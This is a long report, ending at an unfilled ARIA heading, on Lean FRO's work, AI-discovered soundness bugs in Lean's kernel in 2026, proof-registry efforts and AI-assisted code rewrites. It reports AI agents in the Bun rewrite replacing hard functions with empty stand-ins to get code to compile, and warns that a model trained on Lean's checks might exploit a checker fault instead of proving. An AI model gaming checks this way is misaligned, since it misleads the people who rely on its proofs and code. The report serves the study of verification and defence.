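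The standard library is the set of basic parts, such as lists, dates and network connections, that every program in a language can use. Programmers could take version 1.0 as a sign that these parts had stopped changing. Early in 2026 de Moura still described the library as on track for that summer, so the schedule slipped within months.

Lean FRO delivered much of what it planned. It released `grind` in August 2025, and by January 2026 Mathlib was using it in more than 2,800 places. The standard library gained a web server in April 2026. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes using it to build a complete web application. The application passed the official tests, and the developer judged Lean "somewhat" ready for production.

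The team also did a lot of unplanned work. It started three AI projects, two of which, Tau Ceti and Hex, are described below. In the summer it had to repair kernel faults that AI systems had found. This work probably explains part of the delay, though the new roadmap carries over the late items without an explanation.

That roadmap covers only six months because Lean FRO thinks its field is changing too quickly for a yearly plan. Convergent had already reached a similar view of milestones across all its FROs. A shorter plan also suits Lean FRO's own work. Users have often asked for a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program to find mistakes, but Lean FRO decided not to build one because AI agents are already good at finding and fixing bugs. A plan made in 2023 might have committed an engineer to building one for a year.

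The early results are encouraging. The new roadmap promised a command for rechecking a whole project, and Lean FRO had shipped it by mid-October (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). But some commitments in the new roadmap are vaguer. The target for the standard library has gone from a release candidate with a deadline to a set of modules approaching stability, and an outsider would find it hard to say in February whether the team had succeeded.

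Changes to the Lean language can break old proofs, which matters to anyone with a large body of Lean code. In January de Moura promised that 2026 would be the last year with significant changes to the language and standard library. The September release still renamed many basic theorems, though the old names work with a warning (Lean, 2026). The promise will be hard to keep because the library is unfinished.

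### Who uses Lean

More than 90,000 people or machines installed Lean's VS Code plug-in between the start of 2024 and January 2026, by Lean FRO's count, and more than 50 university courses have used Lean. These figures show growing interest but not how many people use Lean every week. They also leave out AI agents, which can run Lean without an editor and may now be its heaviest users.

Lean suits AI companies because it checks proofs automatically. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times, and Lean accepts or rejects each attempt, which provides a reliable reward for training. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around Lean, and in July 2024 its system reached silver-medal standard, one point short of gold, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics contest for school students. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold at the 2025 Olympiad using Lean.

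But according to a talk from Lean FRO, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold in 2025 with models that reasoned in ordinary language. By then an AI system didn't need Lean to be good at mathematics. Lean has since become more important for letting other people check the results, because AI systems now produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof Nexus had proved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September Anthropic's Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in eleven days according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Buzzard had been leading a human project to do the same since 2023. Claude's proof is about 13 million lines long, while Lean's homepage describes Mathlib as "over a million". When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the proof, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent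 him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which he used to confirm that it compiled.

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code, which is mild evidence that the checking helps. But Xena also reports that, among 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper's main result settles an algebra question that had been open since 1960, while its code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw "Lean" beside that paper could easily conclude that a computer had checked the main result.

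### How much of this came from the FRO?

Lean was already popular with mathematicians before Lean FRO existed. In late 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a difficult new proof of his, and *Nature* reported their success the following year. The community's main chat forum had 5,000 members by November 2021 and 10,000 by September 2024. Volunteers finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4 the month the FRO began. AlphaProof's silver medal came only a year later, so Google DeepMind must have been building on a system that largely predated the FRO.

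Outsiders have also kept improving Lean itself. According to de Moura (2026), mathematicians had written more than 50,000 lines of extensions to it, in Lean, by May 2026. In January he listed the six most recent releases that had made Mathlib quicker to build. Together they cut build time by roughly 23%, and about a third of that reduction came from a single contribution by Jovan Gerbscheid, who wasn't on the staff.

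Even so, the FRO did things that volunteers had not managed, most clearly the new compiler. Developers started it in late 2022, then left it frozen until 2025, when the team finished it and replaced the old one. The FRO existed for much of that time, so money alone didn't get the compiler finished quickly, but a volunteer project might never have finished it. The team also cut the memory needed to load Mathlib from six gigabytes to three and released a new version of Lean about once a month. By January it had merged more than 7,500 changes. The gains in speed and memory probably matter more than they would have in 2023, because AI companies now write proofs of several million lines.

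Somebody else might have paid for this work. In 2021 the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon $20 million for a centre focused on Lean, led by Avigad, so Lean would probably not have been abandoned. But a university centre depends largely on professors and students, who face the usual pressure to publish. Companies could also have hired engineers to work on Lean, but that was less likely in 2023. Harmonic, the first startup based on Lean, launched in June 2024, and the donations from Harmonic and Amazon came only in 2026.

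The best case for the FRO is therefore that it supported Lean for about three years when Lean had too many users for two researchers to support and too few rich ones to pay for a product. Without the FRO, Lean would probably still be the leading proof assistant because of Mathlib, but it would be slower and harder to use. Companies might also have built private versions, which would have hurt mathematicians most because proofs written for one version might not work in another.

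### Tau Ceti and Hex

AI systems can now write proofs far faster than Mathlib's reviewers can read them. If every company kept its proofs in its own repository and used its own definitions, other people would find them hard to build on. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative launched Tau Ceti in July 2026 to bring some of this work into one open library.

People decide what goes into the library, and AI agents write it. Mathematicians draft a roadmap for a subject, such as partial differential equations, and other people review it. A contributor's agent picks an item, writes the definitions and proofs, and submits them. Automated checks compile the code, then AI reviewers judge it against rules that humans wrote. Under these rules, the reviewers look for definitions that don't match the mathematics and for empty statements, such as a theorem about every even prime greater than two, which is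 true only because no such number exists. The reviewers block the contribution, ask for changes or approve it.

Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions but will not submit its own material to Mathlib, because doing so would overwhelm Mathlib's human reviewers. Mathlib's contributors may take and rework any of it. The project leaves recent research results to others and promises to delete material that gets in the way of a student's project. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, which puts researchers without money at a disadvantage. The organizers acknowledge this and say they aren't sure how to respond.

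Tau Ceti has already been useful to at least one company. In the autumn of 2026 the startup Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Tau Ceti contains the statement of the theorem, in a file that draws on more than 250,000 lines of the library's code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom managed to prove the theorem, because an error in them would probably have made the theorem false.

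*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) suggests a compromise between the two libraries. People would check that definitions and statements match the mathematics but would not read the proofs, which Lean already checks. For the classification theorem, that would mean reading 5,600 lines instead of 250,000, which a few specialists could do in weeks. Tau Ceti's organizers are working on tools for such audits. Until people use them, a theorem in Tau Ceti gives less assurance than one in Mathlib, even though the same kernel has checked both.

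Hex, which Lean FRO first released on 8 July 2026, applies a similar division of labour to programs. It is a set of libraries for exact calculations in algebra. Humans write the specification of each routine, and AI agents write both the code and the proof that it meets the specification. For example, this code defines a table of nine whole numbers and calculates its determinant, a number that shows, among other things, whether a set of equations has exactly one solution:

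```
def M : Matrix Int 3 3 := #m[2, 1, 1; 1, 2, 1; 1, 1, 2]
#eval M.det   -- 4
```

Ordinary software gives the same answer without a proof. Hex also includes the LLL algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Hex can prove that the vector it returns is short.

leanprover's *hex* keeps the routines separate from the proofs that connect them to Mathlib, so a programmer can use the code without loading the whole library. Lean FRO says the results are already competitive with the best unverified software, but it hasn't put figures to this in its roadmap. Hex is a better fit for an FRO than Tau Ceti, because each routine has an exact specification and a clear end point, whereas a library of all basic mathematics could absorb any amount of work.

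## Faults in Lean's proof checker in 2026

Between July and September 2026, people working with AI models found four soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, each of which could make it accept a proof of a false statement, and two faults in the surrounding software. Lean FRO repaired all six, but AI models keep getting better at finding such faults, and the organization's term ends in 2028.

A proof assistant that accepts one false statement can be used to prove any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. If Lean accepted that 0 = 1, for example, anyone could multiply both sides by a number n and conclude that 0 = n, so all numbers would be equal. Someone who found such a soundness bug could use it to "prove" that an unsafe program was safe.

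### What a user has to trust

The simplest sign that a proof is sound is a pair of blue ticks in the editor, which mean that the kernel has accepted the theorem. Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the ticks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier result whose proof is only a `sorry`. A careful reader should therefore also ask Lean to list the theorem's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. Only Lean's three standard axioms should appear. The program lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, in case some code added a theorem without having it checked.

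These checks are enough to catch honest mistakes. They can fail when the author is dishonest, because Lean lets authors extend it with their own programs, called metaprograms, which run on the reader's machine while Lean builds the project. A malicious metaprogram could interfere with Lean or the computer itself. Lean FRO puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones. This is sensible, since a model trained to pass Lean's checks might find a fault in Lean instead of a proof.

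For these cases Lean FRO built Comparator, originally for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. The reader writes the theorem's statement in one file, and the author supplies the same statement with a proof in another. Comparator builds the author's file in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports the proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the two statements and all the definitions they use are the same, looks for forbidden axioms and runs the proof through the kernel. According to Lean FRO's *Comparator*, the reader can add nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, so that a false proof has to get past both kernels.

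Like the kernel, Comparator can't check whether the statement is the one the reader had in mind. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge to complete "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if ...", where the reader expects the answer "true" or "false". A solver can fill the gap with "the Riemann hypothesis", and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors in a formal statement can let somebody prove it "on a technicality", especially if an AI system wrote the statement too.

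### The Collatz "disproof"

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used an AI model to look for faults in several proof checkers. The model produced seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq, an older proof assistant similar to Lean, and broke some of the independent Lean checkers, but it found no faults in Lean's official kernel. It had better expert hints for some systems than for others, so the counts are a poor guide to which is safest. A fault in Lean's official kernel came to light four months later.

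On 22 July Lean FRO released a fix for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The fault let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept any theorem, but only when both ran in the same process. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) notes that such a metaprogram already had more direct ways to cheat. The fault did not affect Comparator, which keeps the proof author's code separate from the kernel.

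Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, which is almost a century old, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

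On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the supposed disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. Lean FRO pushed a fix one hour later, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it. De Moura explained the fault in a postmortem on 1 August, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When the kernel processed one kind of nested definition, it discarded part of it without checking that part. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the fault, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the discarded part.

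Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator did not stop this one when it used only the official kernel. Nanoda did check the discarded part, but it had an unrelated fault, which Jeremy Chen had reported about a week before Gopinathan's report. The false proof exploited both faults at once. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had ported that section from the official code.

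Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find such faults. Breitner's explanation fits later events better, since OpenAI's models found several more faults in August.

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as users keep both programs up to date, because the false proof needed a different bug in each. But in mid-July, before nanoda was repaired, the same proof would probably have passed all three checkers. The proof's subject also helped to expose it, since most mathematicians expect the Collatz conjecture to be true and a disproof was bound to attract scrutiny. Even so, nobody reported the fault for three days. A false proof that a program never leaks a password would not have stood out from other security proofs.

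### More faults in August and September

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more faults that allowed a false proof, two in the kernel and one in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while the kernel runs. Lean FRO repaired them in August. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) lists which independent checkers each one affected, so they can be compared with the two July faults.

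| Fault | Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code running in the same process as the kernel (22 July) | Official kernel | Comparator |
| Part of a definition left unchecked (28 July) | Official kernel, Comparator without a second kernel, lean4lean | Up-to-date nanoda |
| Results that depended on the order of earlier comparisons (August) | Official kernel | Nanoda, Breitner's new lean-inductive-models |
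| Faulty test of whether something is a proposition (August) | Official kernel, nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
| Memory error in Lean's runtime (August) | Official kernel | Nanoda and others that don't use the runtime |

Nanoda and lean4lean each shared at least one fault with the official kernel, but as far as Lean FRO knows, no fault in the table affected up-to-date versions of all three. This is good evidence for using several checkers, and for choosing ones written without copying from each other.

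In September the security company Trail of Bits published a screenshot of Lean with blue ticks beside a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its researchers had found a fault in a Lean function that extracts pieces of text while they were trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that the kernel was sound in this case. The fault was in every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean FRO included the repair in the test release of the next version.

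Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a critical commentary on the Collatz episode, mentions those in Isabelle and says someone might find a very serious new one at any time. But Lean is an unusually attractive target because AI companies use it heavily. According to Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), de Moura said of the Collatz fault, "This is going to keep happening". Brossard also noted that the Lean project had no published security policy and had not turned on GitHub's private vulnerability reporting, so anyone who found a fault that August would have had to work out how to report it privately.

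### How Lean FRO responded

Part of the response was to change the official kernel. It now checks rules that it generates and previously accepted without checking, and it no longer computes with enormous numbers. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) adds that Lean requires a newer version of an outside arithmetic library, because older versions had bugs that could produce unsound results.

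Lean FRO also promised to support more independent kernels. In a June talk, Lean FRO (2026) had already listed four, including the official one, and said that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The kernels vary in how independent they are. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation", because its code derives from the official kernel's.

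Lean4lean is also useful because it is written in Lean, so its developers can use Lean to prove that it works correctly. They had done this for parts of the kernel by 2024, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the work exposed one soundness bug. A complete proof would rule out faults like the Collatz one, where the code doesn't do what Lean's logic requires. De Moura announced in October that Lean now ships with verified kernels. Their users still have to trust the compiler, the hardware and the description of Lean's logic used in the correctness proofs.

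The Lean Kernel Arena website runs each checker on a collection of valid proofs, invalid proofs and doubtful cases. It ranks the checkers by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept, then by how many valid proofs they wrongly reject, and then by speed on Mathlib. In February Breitner (2026) reported five checkers, of which three (the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean) were complete and had passed every test, though not all at the same time. All three turned out to have faults that summer. A perfect score therefore means that a checker avoids the known mistakes, and the tests improve as people find new ones. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* shows that version 4.35.0 gives the right answer on all 247 tests that have one and takes about 34 minutes to check Mathlib.

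None of this helps users who don't run the extra checks. Lean FRO therefore planned simple commands for running them. `lake check` would recheck a whole project with the official kernel, adding a kernel's name would select that kernel instead, and `lake check --paranoid` would use every kernel that comes with Lean. Lean FRO also planned a mode in which building a project skips the kernel, so that nobody mistakes a successful build for a checked proof. The basic command is already available, and Comparator now comes with Lean.

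### Palomar

In *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, Tao announced a public registry of the same name for results verified in Lean. He explained that someone who isn't an expert in Lean will struggle to check either a theorem's proof or its statement. Lean FRO incubated Palomar with ICARM, a mathematics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and Tao sits on its scientific advisory board.

An author submits a fixed version of a project with the main statement in a separate, human-readable file of at most 1,000 lines. The proof can be any length. The statement may use definitions only from Lean, Mathlib, CSLib and Tau Ceti, and the registry prominently flags any from the last two because they give a reader more to trust. Palomar runs Comparator with the official kernel and two independent ones, then publishes the exact statement, the libraries it depends on and the reviewers' comments.

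The human reading is the important part, because software alone would have passed about 38 theorems in the OpenAI papers released in October whose Lean code didn't state the paper's main result. Palomar warns in its template for authors that a successful check doesn't establish that a result is significant, new or faithful to its source. The human reading will be hard to scale, because a 1,000-line statement could take a specialist hours. Palomar will need either many reviewers or a strict policy on what it accepts.

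### Upkeep without an end date

Lean's compiler and standard library suit an organization with a fixed term fairly well, because they will eventually work and need few changes. The kernel is much smaller, but checking it for faults has no natural end, because each stronger AI model can search it again. The clean result from March shows that one search that finds nothing proves little. Lean FRO plans to work with AI research teams that have early access to the next generation of models, but later generations will follow.

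The potential harm from a fault in Lean is also growing. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Lean as "becoming load-bearing for various AI safety proposals", partly because people hope to rewrite important software with proofs of its security. A fault would be most harmful in such software, since an attacker could benefit from a false proof that nobody had reason to doubt. It could also spoil AI training by rewarding a model for exploiting the checker.

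The planned Lean Foundation could take over this work, which is probably small enough for it. Outsiders found all six faults, and Bailey's nanoda shows that people outside the organization can write good checkers. The foundation would mainly have to receive reports, repair the official kernel and maintain the tests. If that took three engineers at $300,000 a year each, it would cost $900,000 a year, about a sixth of what 19 staff cost now. On this view, the FRO should build the checkers and commands, then leave the foundation to maintain them.

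I think this reply is mostly right, but the handover will be harder for the kernel than for the rest of Lean. Without a maintainer, the kernel could be unsafe the day after someone finds a fault, rather than slowly going out of date as a web server would. The July repair took an hour because people who knew the kernel well were being paid to work on Lean. Companies that use Lean would also benefit from the upkeep whether or not they contributed to it, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it.

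An endowment would avoid that problem. At a payout of 4% a year, providing $900,000 annually would take a fund of $22.5 million. That is three quarters of a typical FRO's budget, and the FRO would have to raise it while still paying for other work. It would be cheaper for several AI companies each to sign a long contract to cover one engineer's salary. They have an interest in a sound kernel because they train their models on whether it accepts a proof.

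## Securing critical software

In *The Great Refactor*, published by the Institute for Progress in 2025, Bradley and Sastry propose an FRO that would use AI to move 100 million lines of open-source software into a safer programming language before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. There is no sign that anyone has founded it. Since the proposal came out, companies have used AI to rewrite programs of more than half a million lines, and Anthropic has used it to prove that parts of 123 open-source libraries can't crash under stated conditions. The proposed translation work now looks much easier than it did, but getting volunteers to adopt and maintain the new code does not.

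### How a memory error becomes a security hole

Programmers wrote much of the world's basic software in C and C++, languages that let a program read or change almost any part of its own memory. This piece of C shows the danger:

```
char word[4] = {'b', 'i', 'r', 'd'};
for (int i = 0; i < 500; i++)
    putchar(word[i]);
```

The first line sets aside four bytes for a word. The loop then prints 500 bytes, so after "bird" the program may print whatever comes next in memory, which could be a password. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 worked similarly. It was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. An attacker sent a server a short message but claimed it was long, and the server sent back the message along with a chunk of its own memory. Bradley and Sastry count at least half a million affected servers and put the cleanup cost at $500 million or more. OpenSSL had about five core developers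 at the time.

In Rust, the language that Bradley and Sastry chose, the same loop would stop with an error at the fifth byte. Rust catches some other mistakes before the program runs, such as "use after free", in which a program gives memory back to the system and later uses it again, when it may hold something else. The compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects programs that make this mistake.

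Rust's memory-safety guarantee has gaps. Programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which switches off some of the checks, and they have to do so when they call a library written in C. The compiler also has known bugs that let code without `unsafe` break the rules, and the Rust Project's *Project Zero* is a plan to fix all of them. Memory safety also doesn't stop other kinds of attack. Bradley and Sastry estimate that memory errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. They also cite the Log4j flaw of 2021 as a warning about volunteer-run software, but Log4j was written in Java, which is already memory-safe, so translating it into Rust would not have removed the flaw.

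### The Great Refactor

The proposed FRO would look for widely used libraries that have few maintainers and enough tests to show whether a translation works. It would start with software that reads files or handles network traffic, where the worst flaws have tended to occur. AI would translate each library, and engineers would check the result and help users switch.

Bradley and Sastry considered a DARPA project, a new government team and a federally funded research centre before settling on an FRO. They thought an independent organization would attract better staff, could take private money, and could change its methods as AI improved. DARPA already had a programme, TRACTOR, for research on translating C into Rust, but it wasn't set up to get finished libraries into use.

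The budget comes to $98.15 million over five years:

| Item | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| 43 staff | $69.9 million |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10 million |
| Rent, legal and other overheads | $8.25 million |
| AI services | $5 million |
| Outside security testing and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million |

That is about twice the budget of the largest ordinary FROs. Bradley and Sastry wanted the US government to provide $50–75 million and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon to contribute 30–40% of the total.

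They expected the work to save $2 billion. They assumed that every vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix and that attackers exploit 0.5% of them, with each exploited vulnerability costing another $4.8 million, so the average vulnerability costs $27,000. A saving of $2 billion then requires about 74,000 memory errors in the 100 million lines, or one in every 1,350 lines. They don't give a source for that density. With a tenth as many errors, the work would still save $200 million, twice the budget, but only if everyone who used the old libraries switched to the new ones.

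IFP still called the project "our proposal" on its web page in June 2026. An IEEE Spectrum article, summarized by daily.dev, listed raising the $100 million among the remaining challenges. None of Convergent's ten American FROs does this work.

### Two rewrites in 2026

According to the same article, AI tools could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with oversight. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner translated Bun, a program a hundred times that size that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He had written it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer much as C does, and its users kept running into crashes and memory leaks. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model for the translation.

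*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into about 780,000 lines of Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and tried the resulting guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a piece of code, and two others looked for mistakes in the change without seeing the translator's reasoning. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some copies replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change the instructions.

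Sumner could trust the result because Bun's tests made more than a million automatic checks and were written in a language that didn't depend on Zig, so they ran unchanged on the new version. *8th July 2026* (Willison, 2026) also identifies these tests as the crucial factor. They didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the Zig program did necessary work inside an internal check. Rust removes checks of that type from finished programs, so the new version silently skipped the work.

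The compiler also missed some bugs. One translated function passed memory to a C library, and Rust automatically freed that memory when the function ended, before the library had finished with it. The library would then use the memory and free it again. Rust is meant to prevent this kind of bug, but its compiler doesn't check what C code does with memory, so the code compiled. An AI reviewer found the bug before the merge.

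Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs, and that Anthropic's own coding tool has run on it since June. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, is less impressed, noting that by 27 July Bun had gone 11 weeks without a stable release, and that the number of open changes from its coding bot had almost doubled in 18 days, from 1,277 to 2,475. Lockwood adds that Anthropic benefits from the story and that few volunteer projects could spend $15,000 a day.

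GitHub's rewrite was slower and more cautious. Over about 14.5 weeks, Stephen Toub led the move of the software behind its Copilot coding assistant from TypeScript to Rust. He replaced it piece by piece, in 128 sets of changes, while colleagues continued to release new versions (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that the AI bill was roughly $120,000 for more than 800,000 lines and that no human read all of them.

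### What a line costs

| Project | Lines | AI bill | AI cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Refactor (planned) | 100 million | $5 million | 5 cents |
| GitHub | 800,000 of new Rust | $120,000 | 15 cents |
| Bun, by new code | 780,000 of Rust | $165,000 | 21 cents |
| Bun, by old code | 535,496 of Zig | $165,000 | 31 cents |

Translating 100 million lines would cost $15 million in AI services at GitHub's rate and $31 million at Bun's rate for old code. Bradley and Sastry's figure of $5 million was therefore too low by a factor of three to six at 2026 prices, though they expected AI to keep getting cheaper. Speed is no longer an obstacle, because Sumner's team of agents translated nearly 49,000 lines of Zig a day. At that rate, two teams working without a break could translate 100 million lines in under three years.

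The Great Refactor's whole budget comes to 98 cents a line, more than six times what GitHub spent per line on AI. But GitHub's figure excludes pay. At $300,000 per person-year, Toub's 14.5 weeks of work would add about $84,000 and bring GitHub's cost to 25 cents a line, not counting the time of colleagues who reviewed the code and connected it to other products. Bun's figure excludes Sumner's pay and, as Lockwood notes, the cost of the servers that ran the tests.

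Most of the remaining gap comes from work that neither company had to do. Both rewrote a program they owned and understood, and neither had to persuade an outsider to accept the result. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) also lists similar projects at Shopify, X and Discord, which involved those companies' own products too. GitHub is also a weak precedent because its original code was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, so the rewrite gives little evidence of how well AI handles the tangled memory management of old C code. Bun is a better guide, but it had far better tests than a neglected library is likely to have.

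### Proofs for 123 libraries

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specializes in formal verification, published proofs about 123 software libraries without rewriting them in a new language. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source code by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library in OSS-Fuzz already has small test programs that pass these inputs to it, and Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these programs into specifications. The proofs show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the test program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

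Claude wrote the proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, about 180 million lines in all. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, a program of 18,000 machine instructions took around 600,000 lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them unnoticed for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files.

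The usual benchmark for the cost of formal verification is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At $300,000 per person-year, that is $6 million, or about $690 per line of C, which few projects could have justified.

But the seL4 proof showed that the kernel meets its specification, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a test program doesn't crash. A library that answered every request with an empty file could pass. Claude went further with the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, and proved that it follows the published standard for the format. The no-crash proofs also cover only the parts of a library that the test programs reach, running in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V chips, according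 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). These chips are much rarer in servers and phones than Intel's or Arm's designs.

They also rely on the proof checker, since nobody will read 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, welcomed AI-written proofs because a checker would reject any nonsense and was almost impossible to fool. The faults that AI models found in Rocq and Lean during 2026 suggest that this was optimistic.

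This work offers an alternative to the Great Refactor. Bradley and Sastry saw Rust as a step on the way to formal verification, but Claude verified the compiled code directly, so a maintainer can keep a library in C without learning Rust. But a proof applies to only one version of a program. Every change to the code may break it, and somebody has to run the AI again. Rust's compiler repeats its checks automatically each time anyone builds the program, and covers code that no test reaches. Rust is probably the better choice for a library that changes every week, while a proof may be enough for one that hardly changes.

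### What is still hard

Writing specifications is hard because somebody has to decide what a program should do. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this work by using existing test programs, and for zlib they had a published standard. Most libraries have neither a standard nor a complete description of their behaviour, and their users may rely on quirks that nobody intended. Translation has the same problem, because the tests define a correct copy. Neglected libraries are the most worth fixing but the least likely to have good tests. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor suggests verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt each one, and also suggests paying for better benchmarks of how well AI writes specifications.

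Human reviewers can't keep up either. The Great Refactor's budget includes 15 engineers to validate translations. Over five years, each would be responsible for 1.3 million lines a year, or nearly 6,000 every working day. They could investigate cases where the old and new programs behave differently, but they couldn't read all the code. Bradley and Sastry planned to build an automatic system for comparing the two programs. After Bun, that system looks like the most valuable thing the FRO could make, since other people could use it on libraries the FRO didn't translate.

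Somebody then has to maintain the result. In *The cost of saying yes has changed*, written for GitHub, Abuadas (2026) argues that AI has made code cheaper to write but not to own. A new Rust library needs someone to answer bug reports, release urgent fixes and decide which features to refuse. If the original C version is kept as well, both libraries will need maintenance.

Volunteer maintainers may not want their code rewritten. Dnsmasq, which runs in home routers and Android phones, had one main maintainer when researchers found serious memory errors in it in 2017. A maintainer in that position might reasonably refuse a complete rewrite in a language they don't know, especially if no human has read the new code. Bradley and Sastry set aside $2 million a year for stipends and other help. If the average library had 100,000 lines, the FRO would translate a thousand libraries, and the money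 would come to $10,000 per library over five years. Bradley and Sastry intended to support only some projects, but even if they chose a tenth of them, each would get $20,000 a year. The FRO would also have to persuade Linux distributions, which bundle the libraries that most servers use, to adopt the new versions. It would then have to wait for operators of old equipment to install updates.

### Will companies pay?

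Companies already have good reasons to help secure these libraries. Their products depend on them, and the AI bill for a rewrite the size of GitHub's is now less than half the yearly cost of one engineer. AI companies also have a stake because their models make it easier to find and exploit flaws, and fixing some of those flaws is good publicity. Anthropic and Theorem covered 123 libraries without waiting for a government programme. If each of the largest technology companies did the same every year, there would be little left for an FRO to translate or prove.

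Some non-profits are also ready to take on the results. The Rust Foundation's Innovation Lab gives Rust projects a legal home and administrative help. One of these projects is Rustls, an encryption library. Berkowitz lists its earlier supporters as the non-profit Internet Security Research Group and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency.

But the Innovation Lab accepts only projects that already have funding, and Rustls got much of its help from a non-profit and a government. OpenSSL is a more discouraging example, because only about five people were maintaining it when Heartbleed was discovered, although its users included many of the richest companies in the world. Companies that share a library have the same reason to let others pay for it as companies that share Lean. One-off projects avoid this problem because the company that does the work gets the credit, but re-proving a new version of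 a library that was in last year's announcement earns little credit.

Companies will probably keep supplying translations and proofs, at least for well-known libraries with good tests. They are less likely to write specifications for obscure libraries or spend months persuading unfamiliar maintainers to work with them. An FRO set up today could therefore be smaller than the one Bradley and Sastry designed, with fewer engineers validating translations and more people working with maintainers. It could produce a public collection of specifications and tests for a few hundred neglected libraries, and software that automatically rechecks each new release. The team could build these in five years, but running them would cost money every year afterwards. As with Lean's kernel, the organization would need a long-term funder before its term ended.

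## ARIA: AI guarantees and AI hardware

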